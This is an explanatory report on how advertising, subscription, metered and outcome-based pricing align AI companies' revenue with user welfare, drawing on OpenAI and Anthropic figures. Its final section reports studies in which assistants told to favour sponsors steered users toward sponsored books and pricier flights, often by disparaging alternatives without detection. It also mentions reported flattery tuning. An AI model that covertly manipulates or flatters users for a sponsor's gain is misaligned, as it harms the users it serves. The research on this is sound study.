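# How advertising, subscriptions and pay-for-results pricing tie an AI company's revenue to its users' welfare

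## How do AI assistants make money, and when does that follow the user's good?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary written or spoken language. Every reply uses computing power, which costs the company money. A company's revenue model defines who pays it and what triggers the payment. Advertisers can pay for a place beside the answers. Users can pay a fixed monthly fee (a flat subscription). Customers can also pay for each unit of use (metered pricing) or only when the assistant achieves a defined result (outcome-based pricing).

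The choice of revenue model matters to users because a company has a reason to produce more of whatever triggers payment, which only sometimes leaves the user better off. People disagree about which model does this most reliably, and some of the most vocal are companies that have already chosen one and have a financial interest in the answer.

### Who pays, and for what

With advertising, a third party pays the AI company. An advertiser may pay each time its ad appears, each time someone clicks on it, or each time someone who saw it buys something or signs up (a "conversion"). Most advertisers in ChatGPT pay per click or against a performance goal, according to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026). So OpenAI may earn very little from a long conversation in which the user clicks on nothing, and more from a moment when the user might buy something.

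OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads, then shows the most relevant one first. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. About 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad in August 2026, according to figures from the web analytics firm Similarweb in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*, and the ads appeared when a question showed clear intent to buy. That percentage is one measure of ad load, the share of what a user sees that is advertising.

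With a flat monthly subscription, the user pays at the start of the month and the company earns nothing more from them until the next renewal. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro both cost $20 a month. Each message the user sends during the month costs the company money, up to the plan's usage limit. The company therefore has a reason to spend little on the current month's answers, but it also has a reason to keep the user from cancelling, and the two can conflict.

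Under metered pricing, customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, lists the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, a hypothetical job that involves reading 100,000 tokens and writing 20,000 costs 80 cents, half for reading and half for writing. If the model needs twice as many tokens of each kind to reach the same result, the customer pays $1.60 for no additional benefit.

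Agents, meaning assistants that work through many steps on their own, make this matter more. Sacra points out that spending can grow faster than the number of customers as they delegate more, longer and more complex tasks. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also describes customers deploying more agents to complete more steps. The extra steps are often useful, and customers can see the bill and take the job elsewhere, a check that advertising lacks.

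Under outcome-based pricing, the seller is paid only for attempts that succeed. How well this ties revenue to users' welfare depends on whose results are being paid for. This pricing is most common in customer service, where a business pays for each conversation that its AI agent resolves. The person with the complaint pays nothing and has no say in what counts as a resolution. Ads sold by the conversion are also paid for by results, but the result is the one the advertiser wants, and the user may or may not be glad of the purchase.

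Companies also combine these revenue models. Subscribers to ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's low-cost plan, pay a fee and see ads. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per employee per month, plus metered charges for usage. Asking which revenue model applies to a given user therefore makes more sense than asking which one a company has.

### What the companies charge for now

OpenAI earns money from business products, consumer subscriptions, metered access for developers and, since this year, ads, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Most of its users pay nothing. At a briefing on 2 December 2026, the company said it had more than 100 million paid users, out of more than 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had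 told investors that 8.5% of weekly users paid, or about one in twelve, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The paid total is not directly comparable with the 50 million OpenAI reported in February, because the February count covered only consumer plans and the new one adds business plans, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

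OpenAI uses ads to earn money from people who don't subscribe to ChatGPT. It began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026, with logged-in adults on the Free plan and the Go plan. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have no ads. Free users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a principle it calls "answer independence".

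The rollout was quick. Geo News (2026) reported that by 21 October ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, with ads still limited to the Free and Go plans. OpenAI had also begun testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers.

Nearly all the revenue figures for the ads are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so they need more care. Digiday's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* explains that the August figure is one month's revenue times twelve, and estimates that OpenAI had booked only about $330 million from ads by then. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave a run rate of $3 billion in early December. She said it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and rose after Cyber Monday,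 the online shopping day that fell on 30 November. A figure taken at the busiest point of the shopping year probably overstates a normal month. Even without adjusting for that, $3 billion a year is $250 million a month, less than half of the $541 million a month that Digiday calculated OpenAI would have to average from September to reach its target of $2.5 billion for 2026.

Ads are growing fast but are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's total annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Ads make up about 6% of that, or $3 billion a year, up from roughly 2.5% in August. Averaged over all 1.2 billion weekly users, that is $2.50 per user a year, while a Plus subscriber pays $240. The average is crude, since paying users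 mostly see no ads and ads don't run everywhere. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that persuading a free user to subscribe is, for now, worth far more to OpenAI than showing that user more ads.

Anthropic's mix is very different. Its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, shows income from metered use and subscriptions, with no ad tier or sponsored answers (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). In 2025, metered use brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to a Reuters account in Business Standard (*Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, metered use brought in $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%), according to Sacra's reading of the amended filing. Anthropic calls this a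 "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects metered use to remain most of its revenue (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*).

Most of that money comes from organisations. About 11,900 customers, which each spent at least $100,000 over the preceding year, supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The user is often an employee whose employer pays. Having no ads removes advertisers from the relationship between the company and its user, but the user may still not be the customer.

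Google, Meta and Microsoft run assistants beside much larger businesses. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* contrasts this with Google and Meta, which can fall back on advertising and cloud computing. Google can build Gemini into its search engine, office software and phones. Microsoft sells office software by subscription, offers its Copilot assistant alongside it, and resells access to Claude through its cloud platform. An assistant can be worth running even if it earns nothing directly, because it keeps people using a search engine that shows ads or a software subscription that renews each year. That makes it harder for an outsider to work out what the company gains when the assistant does its job well.

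### Lasting welfare, and what it means for profit to follow it

Lasting welfare is how well a person's life goes over months and years, not how satisfied they feel during a session. Coupling is how much a company's profit rises when its product improves the user's lasting welfare and falls when the product harms it.

We can make the link between profit and welfare exact by comparing two versions of the same product. The user's lasting welfare differs between them by ΔW, and the company's profit differs by Δπ. If ΔW and Δπ have the same sign, profit and welfare are coupled for that choice, and the ratio Δπ/ΔW gives the strength of the coupling. If the signs differ, the company earns more from the version that is worse for the user.

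Coupling is a property of individual choices, so a company can profit from being useful overall and still gain from a particular design decision that makes its product slightly less useful. Coupling is also an incentive, which people inside the company may not follow. They may turn down a profitable design because they think it is wrong, or miss a profitable one because nobody measured it.

The hard part of tying revenue to users' lasting welfare is measuring that welfare. A company can't observe it directly, and by the time it shows, many other things have happened to the user. Companies therefore rely on proxy measures to guide their decisions.

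Engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, is the easiest measure to record. People tend to return to products that help them, but they also return when their problem remains unsolved. A user who opens the assistant on ten evenings about the same unpaid claim has as many active days as one who solves a different problem with it on each of ten evenings.

Satisfaction ratings get closer to the user's own view, but they come too early. Someone who has just received a confident, sympathetic draft letter to an insurer can judge its tone and how quickly it was written, but won't know for six weeks whether it works. The early results that OpenAI published for its ads in March 2026 have a similar limit. They showed no effect on the company's measures of consumer trust, and few users dismissed the ads. This is decent evidence that people tolerated the ads, but it has little bearing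 on whether those who clicked bought something they were later glad to have.

Willingness to pay is the most demanding of these signs, since the user gives something up. It's probably also the best, at least where people know what they are buying and can easily stop. But it reflects the buyer's means as well as the product's value. A student who would gain a great deal from a better plan may not have $20 a month to spare, while a well-paid consultant may keep paying for one out of habit. People also pay for things they regret, and employers pay for tools that other people have to use.

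Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo that the company's main measure would change from weekly active users to "time-discounted revenue". Presumably this means expected future revenue, with later dollars counting for less. The change has some merit for users, because expected revenue falls if a product annoys people into leaving, whereas a simple count of users can reward trivial use. But the new measure openly gives more weight to users who bring in more money. Brockman gave the example of spending that could win either more users in one region or more future revenue in another, and said OpenAI should prefer the revenue, other things equal. He added that revenue pays for making capabilities cheaper and more widely available later. That may well be true, but the measure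 doesn't track whether the company uses the money that way.

### One insurance dispute under each revenue model

A worked example with invented numbers shows how the same product decision can look good or bad to a company depending on how it charges.

Suppose an insurer refuses a user's claim, and the user asks an AI assistant for help. The assistant could have one of two designs. Design A finds the relevant clause, drafts the appeal and settles the dispute in one session. Design B is pleasant and always seems to be making progress, but it takes ten sessions and never settles the dispute. Each session costs the company $0.02 to run. Design A is clearly better for the user's lasting welfare.

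| How the company charges | Profit from A | Profit from B | Company earns more from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, $0.05 per session | $0.03 | $0.30 | B, by $0.27 |
| Metered, $0.05 per session | $0.03 | $0.30 | B, by $0.27 |
| $20 monthly fee, already paid | −$0.02 | −$0.20 | A, by $0.18 |
| Next month's $20 fee, if B lifts the chance of renewal from 50% to 60% | $9.98 | $11.80 | B, by $1.82 |
| $5 for a settled dispute | $4.98 | −$0.20 | A, by $5.18 |
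| $5 for a closed conversation | $4.98 | $4.80 | A, by $0.18 |

With ads, each session earns the company three cents after costs, so it makes more from ten sessions than from one. This holds only if a session brings in more than it costs. If ads brought in one cent per session instead of five, the company would lose ten cents on B and only one on A, so it would prefer A. Actual ad revenue could plausibly be above or below the two-cent cost of a session. At the crude average of $2.50 per user per year, someone with three sessions a week brings in about 1.6 cents per session.

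What the user does afterwards also matters. If settling the dispute wins the user's trust and leads to more than nine extra sessions on other matters, A overtakes B even at five cents. Defenders of advertising can fairly say that this is how a good free product is supposed to work. But users must be able to tell the two designs apart, which is easy when a search box is broken and harder when an assistant is always friendly and always seems close to finishing the task.

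Metered pricing at the same five cents gives the company the same profits, but the user now pays 50 cents for B and 5 cents for A. In a household dispute nobody would notice the difference, but a firm that handles thousands of claims would, and might well switch.

Under a subscription that the user has already paid for, A leaves the company 18 cents better off than B, because the company has to fund B's nine wasted sessions. But if the unfinished dispute lifts the chance of renewal from 50% to 60%, B comes out ahead, because the company expects an extra $2 before the cost of serving the additional month. A rise of only 0.9 percentage points would cancel A's saving. Grateful users of A could equally renew more often, and then a subscription would favour A much more strongly than the cost saving alone does. Whether a flat fee favours A therefore depends almost entirely on why people renew.

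Payment by result gives A its largest lead, $5.18, and is the only one of the four arrangements in which the company directly loses money by failing the user. Both depend on how the result is defined. If the company can also collect $5 when the user stops writing and the conversation closes, B earns $4.80 and A's lead shrinks to 18 cents, the difference in running costs. A design that ended the conversation after one session, with the claim still unpaid, would earn $4.98, the same as A.

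## How could advertising change what an assistant does?

In the insurance example, an ad-funded company earned more from a friendly assistant that never finished the job, because ten sessions carry more ads than one. Besides rewarding extra use, advertising could let an advertiser's money influence the answer, and it gives a company that can charge more for well-targeted ads a reason to learn more about its users. It helps to consider these effects separately, because a rule that prevents one can leave the others in place.

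OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite positions on ads early in 2026, and each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic earns most of its money from organisations and gives up fairly little by refusing ads, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users who pay nothing. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January before any ads ran, sets out five principles:

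- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising to make AI more widely available.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Ads are separate and carry a label.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
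- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

### Ads that shape the answer

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, gives the example of someone who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant with no ads to sell would go through possible causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom, and discuss whichever seemed most useful. An ad-funded assistant would also consider whether the conversation could lead to a purchase. Anthropic accepts that helping the user and making a sale often coincide, and someone with a fifteen-year-old mattress may well need a new one. When they don't, the user would struggle to notice, because a recommendation in the middle of advice looks the same whether or not anyone paid for it.

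In the crudest case, a mattress company pays an AI company to instruct its model to mention the mattress. Answer independence forbids this. ChatGPT's ads sit in a labelled box below the reply, and a separate system chooses them. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), that system uses a custom language model to work out what the user wants over several turns and to run the auction for the ad space. An advertiser can't buy a recommendation as long as the ad system sends nothing back to the model that writes the answers.

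Advertising can also shape answers more subtly, without any instruction or deal with an advertiser. Suppose a company tests two versions of its model, and one tends to end its advice on sleep by saying that a good mattress can help. Users of that version click more often on the mattress ad below. If ad revenue then tips a close decision about which version to release, advertising has shaped the answer, even though the ad stayed separate from it. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the people who choose between models can see the revenue figures.

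A thorough answer can also make the ad beneath it less effective. Alex Yip of the analytics firm AppsFlyer pointed out in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* that a paid placement may not appeal to users once the model has established the best options and prices. An ad can have more influence when the answer leaves the choice open.

OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness rules out these subtler versions too, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company keeps it. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, relays the objection that users can't audit answers for a slight tilt without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions on plans with and without ads, which would catch a difference between the plans but miss a change to a model that all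 of them share.

Anthropic adds that developers still have a limited understanding of how training goals shape a model's specific behaviour, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable results. This is a fair worry, but it applies to any goal linked to revenue, including revenue from subscriptions or metered use.

### Ads that reward more use

Anthropic objects even to ads that are kept separate from the assistant's answers, because they still give a company a reason to increase how long people use the assistant and how often they return. It argues that the most useful conversation might be a short one. Each extra reply makes room for another ad, so the company might have the assistant end every answer with a question or an offer to do something else.

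Advertisers want more ad space. In Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable*, Shamsul Chowdhury of the agency Zeno Group compares ChatGPT's roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day with Google's roughly 15 billion searches, and notes that ChatGPT had one ad placement where Google has several. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports a forecast by the analysts New Street Research that commercial chats on ChatGPT will grow from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, while the share of chats carrying ads rises from 20% to 28%. If "commercial chats" in the forecast means chats carrying ads, the higher share explains only a 1.4-fold increase, and the total number of chats would also have to grow about sixfold. Much of that growth could come from new users and better features, but it could also come from a design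 that makes people slower to leave.

OpenAI's answer is its promise not to optimise for time spent, which is a real constraint if the company keeps to it, but a narrow one. The promise leaves out messages sent, days active and weekly returning users, all of which a company can increase without setting a target for minutes. Weekly active users were OpenAI's main measure until Brockman's memo this month. The launch post in February repeated the five headings but omitted the sentence about time spent from its text on long-term value. The post also refers readers to the January principles, so the omission is only weak evidence of a retreat.

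Subscriptions, like advertising, give a company a reason to want people back. Anthropic would like its free users to subscribe, and people seldom subscribe to something they rarely open. With advertising, a company also earns income from the return visits of people who will never subscribe.

### Ads that reward knowing more about the user

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes the sale of ad space as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by the chance that the user will click. The advertiser with the highest result wins and pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's result.

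To use invented numbers, suppose a mattress retailer bids $5 per click to reach the user who can't sleep, and its ad has a 2% chance of being clicked. Its bid is worth 10 cents each time the ad is shown. A meditation app bids $3 with a 5% chance of a click, which is worth 15 cents. The app wins and pays $2 per click, just enough to match the retailer's bid, so OpenAI can expect 5% of $2, or 10 cents, from showing the ad.

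Now suppose the user has mentioned that their mattress is fifteen years old. The retailer's chance of a click rises to 6%, so its bid is now worth 30 cents. The retailer wins and pays $2.50 per click, which at a 6% chance of a click matches the app's 15 cents. The remark has raised OpenAI's expected income from the same reply by half.

The retailer learned nothing about the user in the process. OpenAI can therefore keep its privacy promise and still profit from knowing more about its users, because the promise restricts what advertisers see, not what OpenAI's own ad system uses. That system can use past chats if personalisation is on. This gives a company a reason to build an assistant that asks more questions and remembers more of the answers. Both habits can also improve the advice, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is trying to help users or earn more from ads.

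Ads could match users' prompts much more closely than they do now. The marketing software firm SE Ranking ran about 50,000 commercial prompts in July and found that 14.35% of the ads were no closer to the prompt they appeared with than to a random one, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Since September, advertisers have been able to let AI adapt an ad's headline and description to the conversation, according to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*.

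Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in the week the ads test began. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She worried that advertising based on what they had shared could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. Some users had confided in ChatGPT before it had ads, so they could not have considered ads when deciding what to say.

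### What OpenAI's trust report leaves out

On 26 March, just over six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It cited this, low dismissal rates and improving relevance in support of expanding beyond the United States.

OpenAI gave no figures and didn't define the metrics. Trust could be measured with a survey question about confidence in ChatGPT or a count of closed accounts, and the two could give different results. OpenAI also didn't explain which users it had compared, or how small a fall in trust it could have detected. With so many users, it could probably measure even small changes precisely, so the figures should have been easy to provide.

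The product has also changed a good deal since March, when advertisers still paid by the view for a simple ad below the answer. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, reports only that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", again without numbers. This is a weaker claim than March's, because a measure can fall somewhat and still be strong.

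The biggest problem is that trust is a poor test for hidden influence, and more numbers wouldn't change that. Users will probably trust an assistant less if they notice it steering them towards a product, but otherwise they have no reason to. Trust would probably stay the same whether answers were fully independent or tilted too slightly for anyone to see. A better test would compare the answers themselves, or ask people some months later whether they were glad they bought what they clicked on.

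### Paying by the view, the click or the purchase

How much each route matters depends on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI first sold ads by the view. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that the price fell from $60 per thousand views at launch to as little as $25 within ten weeks. OpenAI then added payment by the click, with bids of $3 to $5. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) argues that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helped someone move forward. At $3 a click, an ad needs one click in every 120 views to bring in as much as it would at $25 per thousand views.

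Charging advertisers per click instead of per view changes which conversations earn the company more. Suppose one user chats about Roman history for 30 replies and another compares mattresses for two, with an ad under every reply. At $25 per thousand views, the history chat earns 75 cents and the mattress chat 5 cents. If the history fan clicks on one ad in a thousand and the mattress buyer on one in twenty, then at $3 a click the history chat earns 9 cents on average and the mattress chat 30 cents.

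Payment by the click therefore gives a company less reason to prolong idle conversation and more reason to create moments when users might buy. Anthropic's point about engagement fits the ads of February 2026 better than today's, while its example of the sleepless user fits today's better. David Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ad business, told AdExchanger that around 20% of questions have direct commercial intent and that others may predict it, such as a question about the best time of year for a family trip to the Alps. An assistant that gently steered the family from the weather to hotels would now be moving them towards the part of the conversation that earns ad revenue.

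A click is still weak evidence that the user benefited, since people click out of curiosity and by mistake. Over the summer, OpenAI began letting advertisers aim for conversions. According to OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, the advertiser picks an event, such as a purchase, and sets the most it would bid for one. The system then calculates a bid for each auction from the predicted likelihood of that event. If a retailer would pay up to $60 for a sale and the system expects 5% of clicks to end in one, the bid is about $3 a click.

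Advertisers in OpenAI's conversion campaigns still pay for clicks or views, and only the targeting is based on conversions, according to OpenAI's help page. This contradicts a description relayed in MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns*, which presented the feature as a way to pay only when the user buys something. OpenAI therefore earns money from a click even if the user buys nothing, although an advertiser who sees few sales will presumably bid less next time.

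The change from aiming for clicks to aiming for purchases can both help and harm users. A purchase is better evidence than a click that the ad offered something they wanted, and misleading headlines are less useful to a system that aims for purchases. But the system also learns which people are most likely to buy and when, and some people buy most readily when they are tired or worried. A purchase that the user regrets can still count as a success. To learn these patterns, the system needs data on what users do after they leave ChatGPT, which advertisers supply through code on their websites (a "pixel") or a direct data feed. Aiming for purchases therefore makes personal data more valuable.

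OpenAI has strong reasons to raise the number of purchases that follow clicks on its ads. In a working paper described by Digiday, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze found that a paid visit from ChatGPT brought US online shops 89 cents in revenue, against $2.45 for one from Google Search. Only 0.37% of the ChatGPT visits ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17% from Google. A shop that paid $3 for a ChatGPT click would lose more than $2 on the average visit, even before the cost of the goods. Actual click prices may be lower, and some visitors come back later to buy. Even so, shops can't keep taking losses this large, so OpenAI will have to either accept less for its clicks or find ways to make them lead to more sales.

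### Have the rules given way?

Hitzig doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. She cites Facebook as a precedent. Early on, it promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig attributes this gradual decline to an advertising model that rewarded engagement.

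She also suggested that the erosion might already have begun, since OpenAI reportedly optimised for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. This part of her argument is weaker because it rests on press reports and an inference, and because a practice that began before OpenAI sold any ads can't have resulted from ad revenue.

Anthropic similarly argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into revenue targets and product development, though it gives no examples. It concedes that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of its concerns, and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It also leaves room to change its own commitment, promising to be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision. Anthropic is interested in having Claude handle purchases from start to finish, but doesn't say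 whether it would take a commission. A commission would give Anthropic a stake in what the user buys, and its claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" would no longer hold. Metered pricing already strains that claim, because Anthropic earns more when a model needs more tokens for the same job.

OpenAI's history shows how quickly a company's attitude to ads can change. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) recounts that Sam Altman, its chief executive, called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" in May 2024 and described advertising as a last resort. By July 2025 he was "not totally against" it, and OpenAI introduced ads seven months later. His earlier statements were opinions rather than promises, but his position changed when the company needed money.

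The financial pressure to earn more from each chat will grow. OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to The Next Web. Based on New Street's forecast of commercial chats, revenue per commercial chat would have to rise from about 5 cents to about 26. Some of the increase could come from showing ads to more users, as fewer than half of eligible US users were seeing them this autumn. The rest would have to come from more ads per chat, or from ads that advertisers will pay more for.

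OpenAI's ad product has already expanded quickly. OpenAI introduced click and conversion bidding, then in October announced image ads for users who are generating pictures. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI was also showing more ads and testing several ads in some responses. These changes don't break a promise, because the February launch post said that more formats, objectives and buying models would follow, and OpenAI never promised to show only one ad. OpenAI would break its promises if it let an ad influence an answer, gave advertisers private conversations or set a target for time spent, but nothing it announced in 2026 does any of these things.

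In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of sponsored agents, in which a user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. OpenAI had already said in January that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions. OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and list of products. The agent is labelled and kept separate from the user's original chat, but it is still an assistant inside ChatGPT that speaks for a seller. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, cited the depth of these conversations as a promising early result. Depth isn't the same as time spent, but a team that values deep conversations will tend to increase the time users spend in them.

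In November OpenAI added a free version, which lets a business publish an agent without buying an ad. Shomair said this wouldn't make ChatGPT recommend the business more often, but that the information a business supplies could help ChatGPT bring it up in more relevant conversations. While the service is free, that is no more troubling than a shop updating its website. But Shomair didn't rule out charging for it later, and businesses would then be paying for something that affects when ChatGPT mentions them.

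OpenAI's change to its rules on ads near health topics is the closest thing to a broken promise. In January and February, it said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, including health, mental health and politics. In April it changed its policy so that medical, legal and financial advice contexts were "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default", as quoted in Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. OpenAI's help page for users now refers to "personal health" where the launch post had "health". Its *Ad policies* still bar ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them, and from those about grief, loneliness or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Ads may therefore appear when a user is comparing blood pressure monitors, but should not when the user is frightened by a parent's stroke.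 It's unclear whether they can appear in a conversation about ordinary trouble sleeping.

OpenAI had tied the original rule to its test and said it would expand as its safeguards matured, so the loosening was not very surprising. But Search Engine Journal found that the company had updated its February post three times, most recently in August, without correcting the old sentence. SE Ranking saw ads on 28.69% of its commercial healthcare prompts in July, so anyone who relies on the launch post will expect broader protection than they have. Because those prompts were shopping questions, the figure doesn't show that ads reached the conversations OpenAI still protects.

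Outside firms now check some parts of the ad business. In its October changes, OpenAI added Kochava and ten other partners to help advertisers trace sales back to their ads, and early experiments compare regions to see whether the ads cause extra sales. Two more firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, are piloting checks of whether ads appear in suitable places, but only in controlled test environments, because OpenAI won't give them access to real conversations. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the pilots can't confirm that ads stay away from vulnerable people in real use. None of the outside work OpenAI announced in October tests whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of its ads.

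## Do assistants steer users to sponsored products when told to?

Researchers have tested assistants that lack answer independence because they are told to favour a sponsor while advising the user. Most models followed the instructions, and in the studies that also tested people, few noticed the steering.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books. Each person picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it, though logistical problems later led the researchers to pay out the book's price instead. A random fifth of the books on display counted as sponsored. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and methods in advance.

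Each participant used one of five set-ups, assigned at random. Four of the set-ups had an assistant, which ran on a model also assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

| Set-up | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
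| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first had a small effect at most, and the difference between search and chat could be due to chance. Telling the chat assistant to persuade users raised the share who picked a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with placement alone, so it changed the choice of about one person in three. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

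For the detection score, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering. Only 22.3% of those who faced open persuasion without labels noticed any steering, but those who did usually named sponsored books.

The assistants rarely lied. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on its rivals, matched it to the reader's tastes, and attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Making the rivals look worse predicted success in steering readers better than praising the sponsored book did. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, but it suggests that checking for false claims about sponsored products would miss most of the steering.

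### What keeping the book says about harm

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. The share keeping their book hardly changed in the search group, but fell by 3 percentage points in the group with neutral descriptions and by about 5 in each of the three persuasion groups.

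Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money. That seems right, but it's weak evidence that the steering was harmless. The books cost $7.40 on average and most participants preferred a dollar from the start, so few can have cared much about their choice. The 5-point fall in the share who kept their book, from about a third, is also a drop of roughly one in seven.

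More importantly, the swap compared the chosen book with a dollar, when the relevant comparison is with the book the person would have chosen without the steering. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the others and no more expensive. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is overpriced or hard to sell on its merits. No one checked a month later whether participants had read the book and liked it.

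The result shows that steering users can leave them just as satisfied. People who used an assistant rated the experience higher than those who used the search engine, though they were no more confident that the book would suit them. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings or on customers changing their minds would see little sign that its assistant had redirected a third of their choices.

### When the sponsored product costs twice as much

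In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants that had to recommend either a cheap flight or one from a sponsoring airline that cost nearly twice as much. The system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to a model, mentioned the commission and asked the model to prioritise the sponsors. They worded the request as a suggestion, so a model that recommended the cheap flight wasn't disobeying.

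All but five models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave better or worse.

This choice is the first of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues identified using rules of cooperative conversation and US advertising law. The table gives an example of how models handled each.

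| Situation | What favours the company | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent products | Recommending the expensive, sponsored one | Over half the time in 18 of 23 models |
| The user has already picked another seller | Bringing up the sponsored alternative | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 81–94% |
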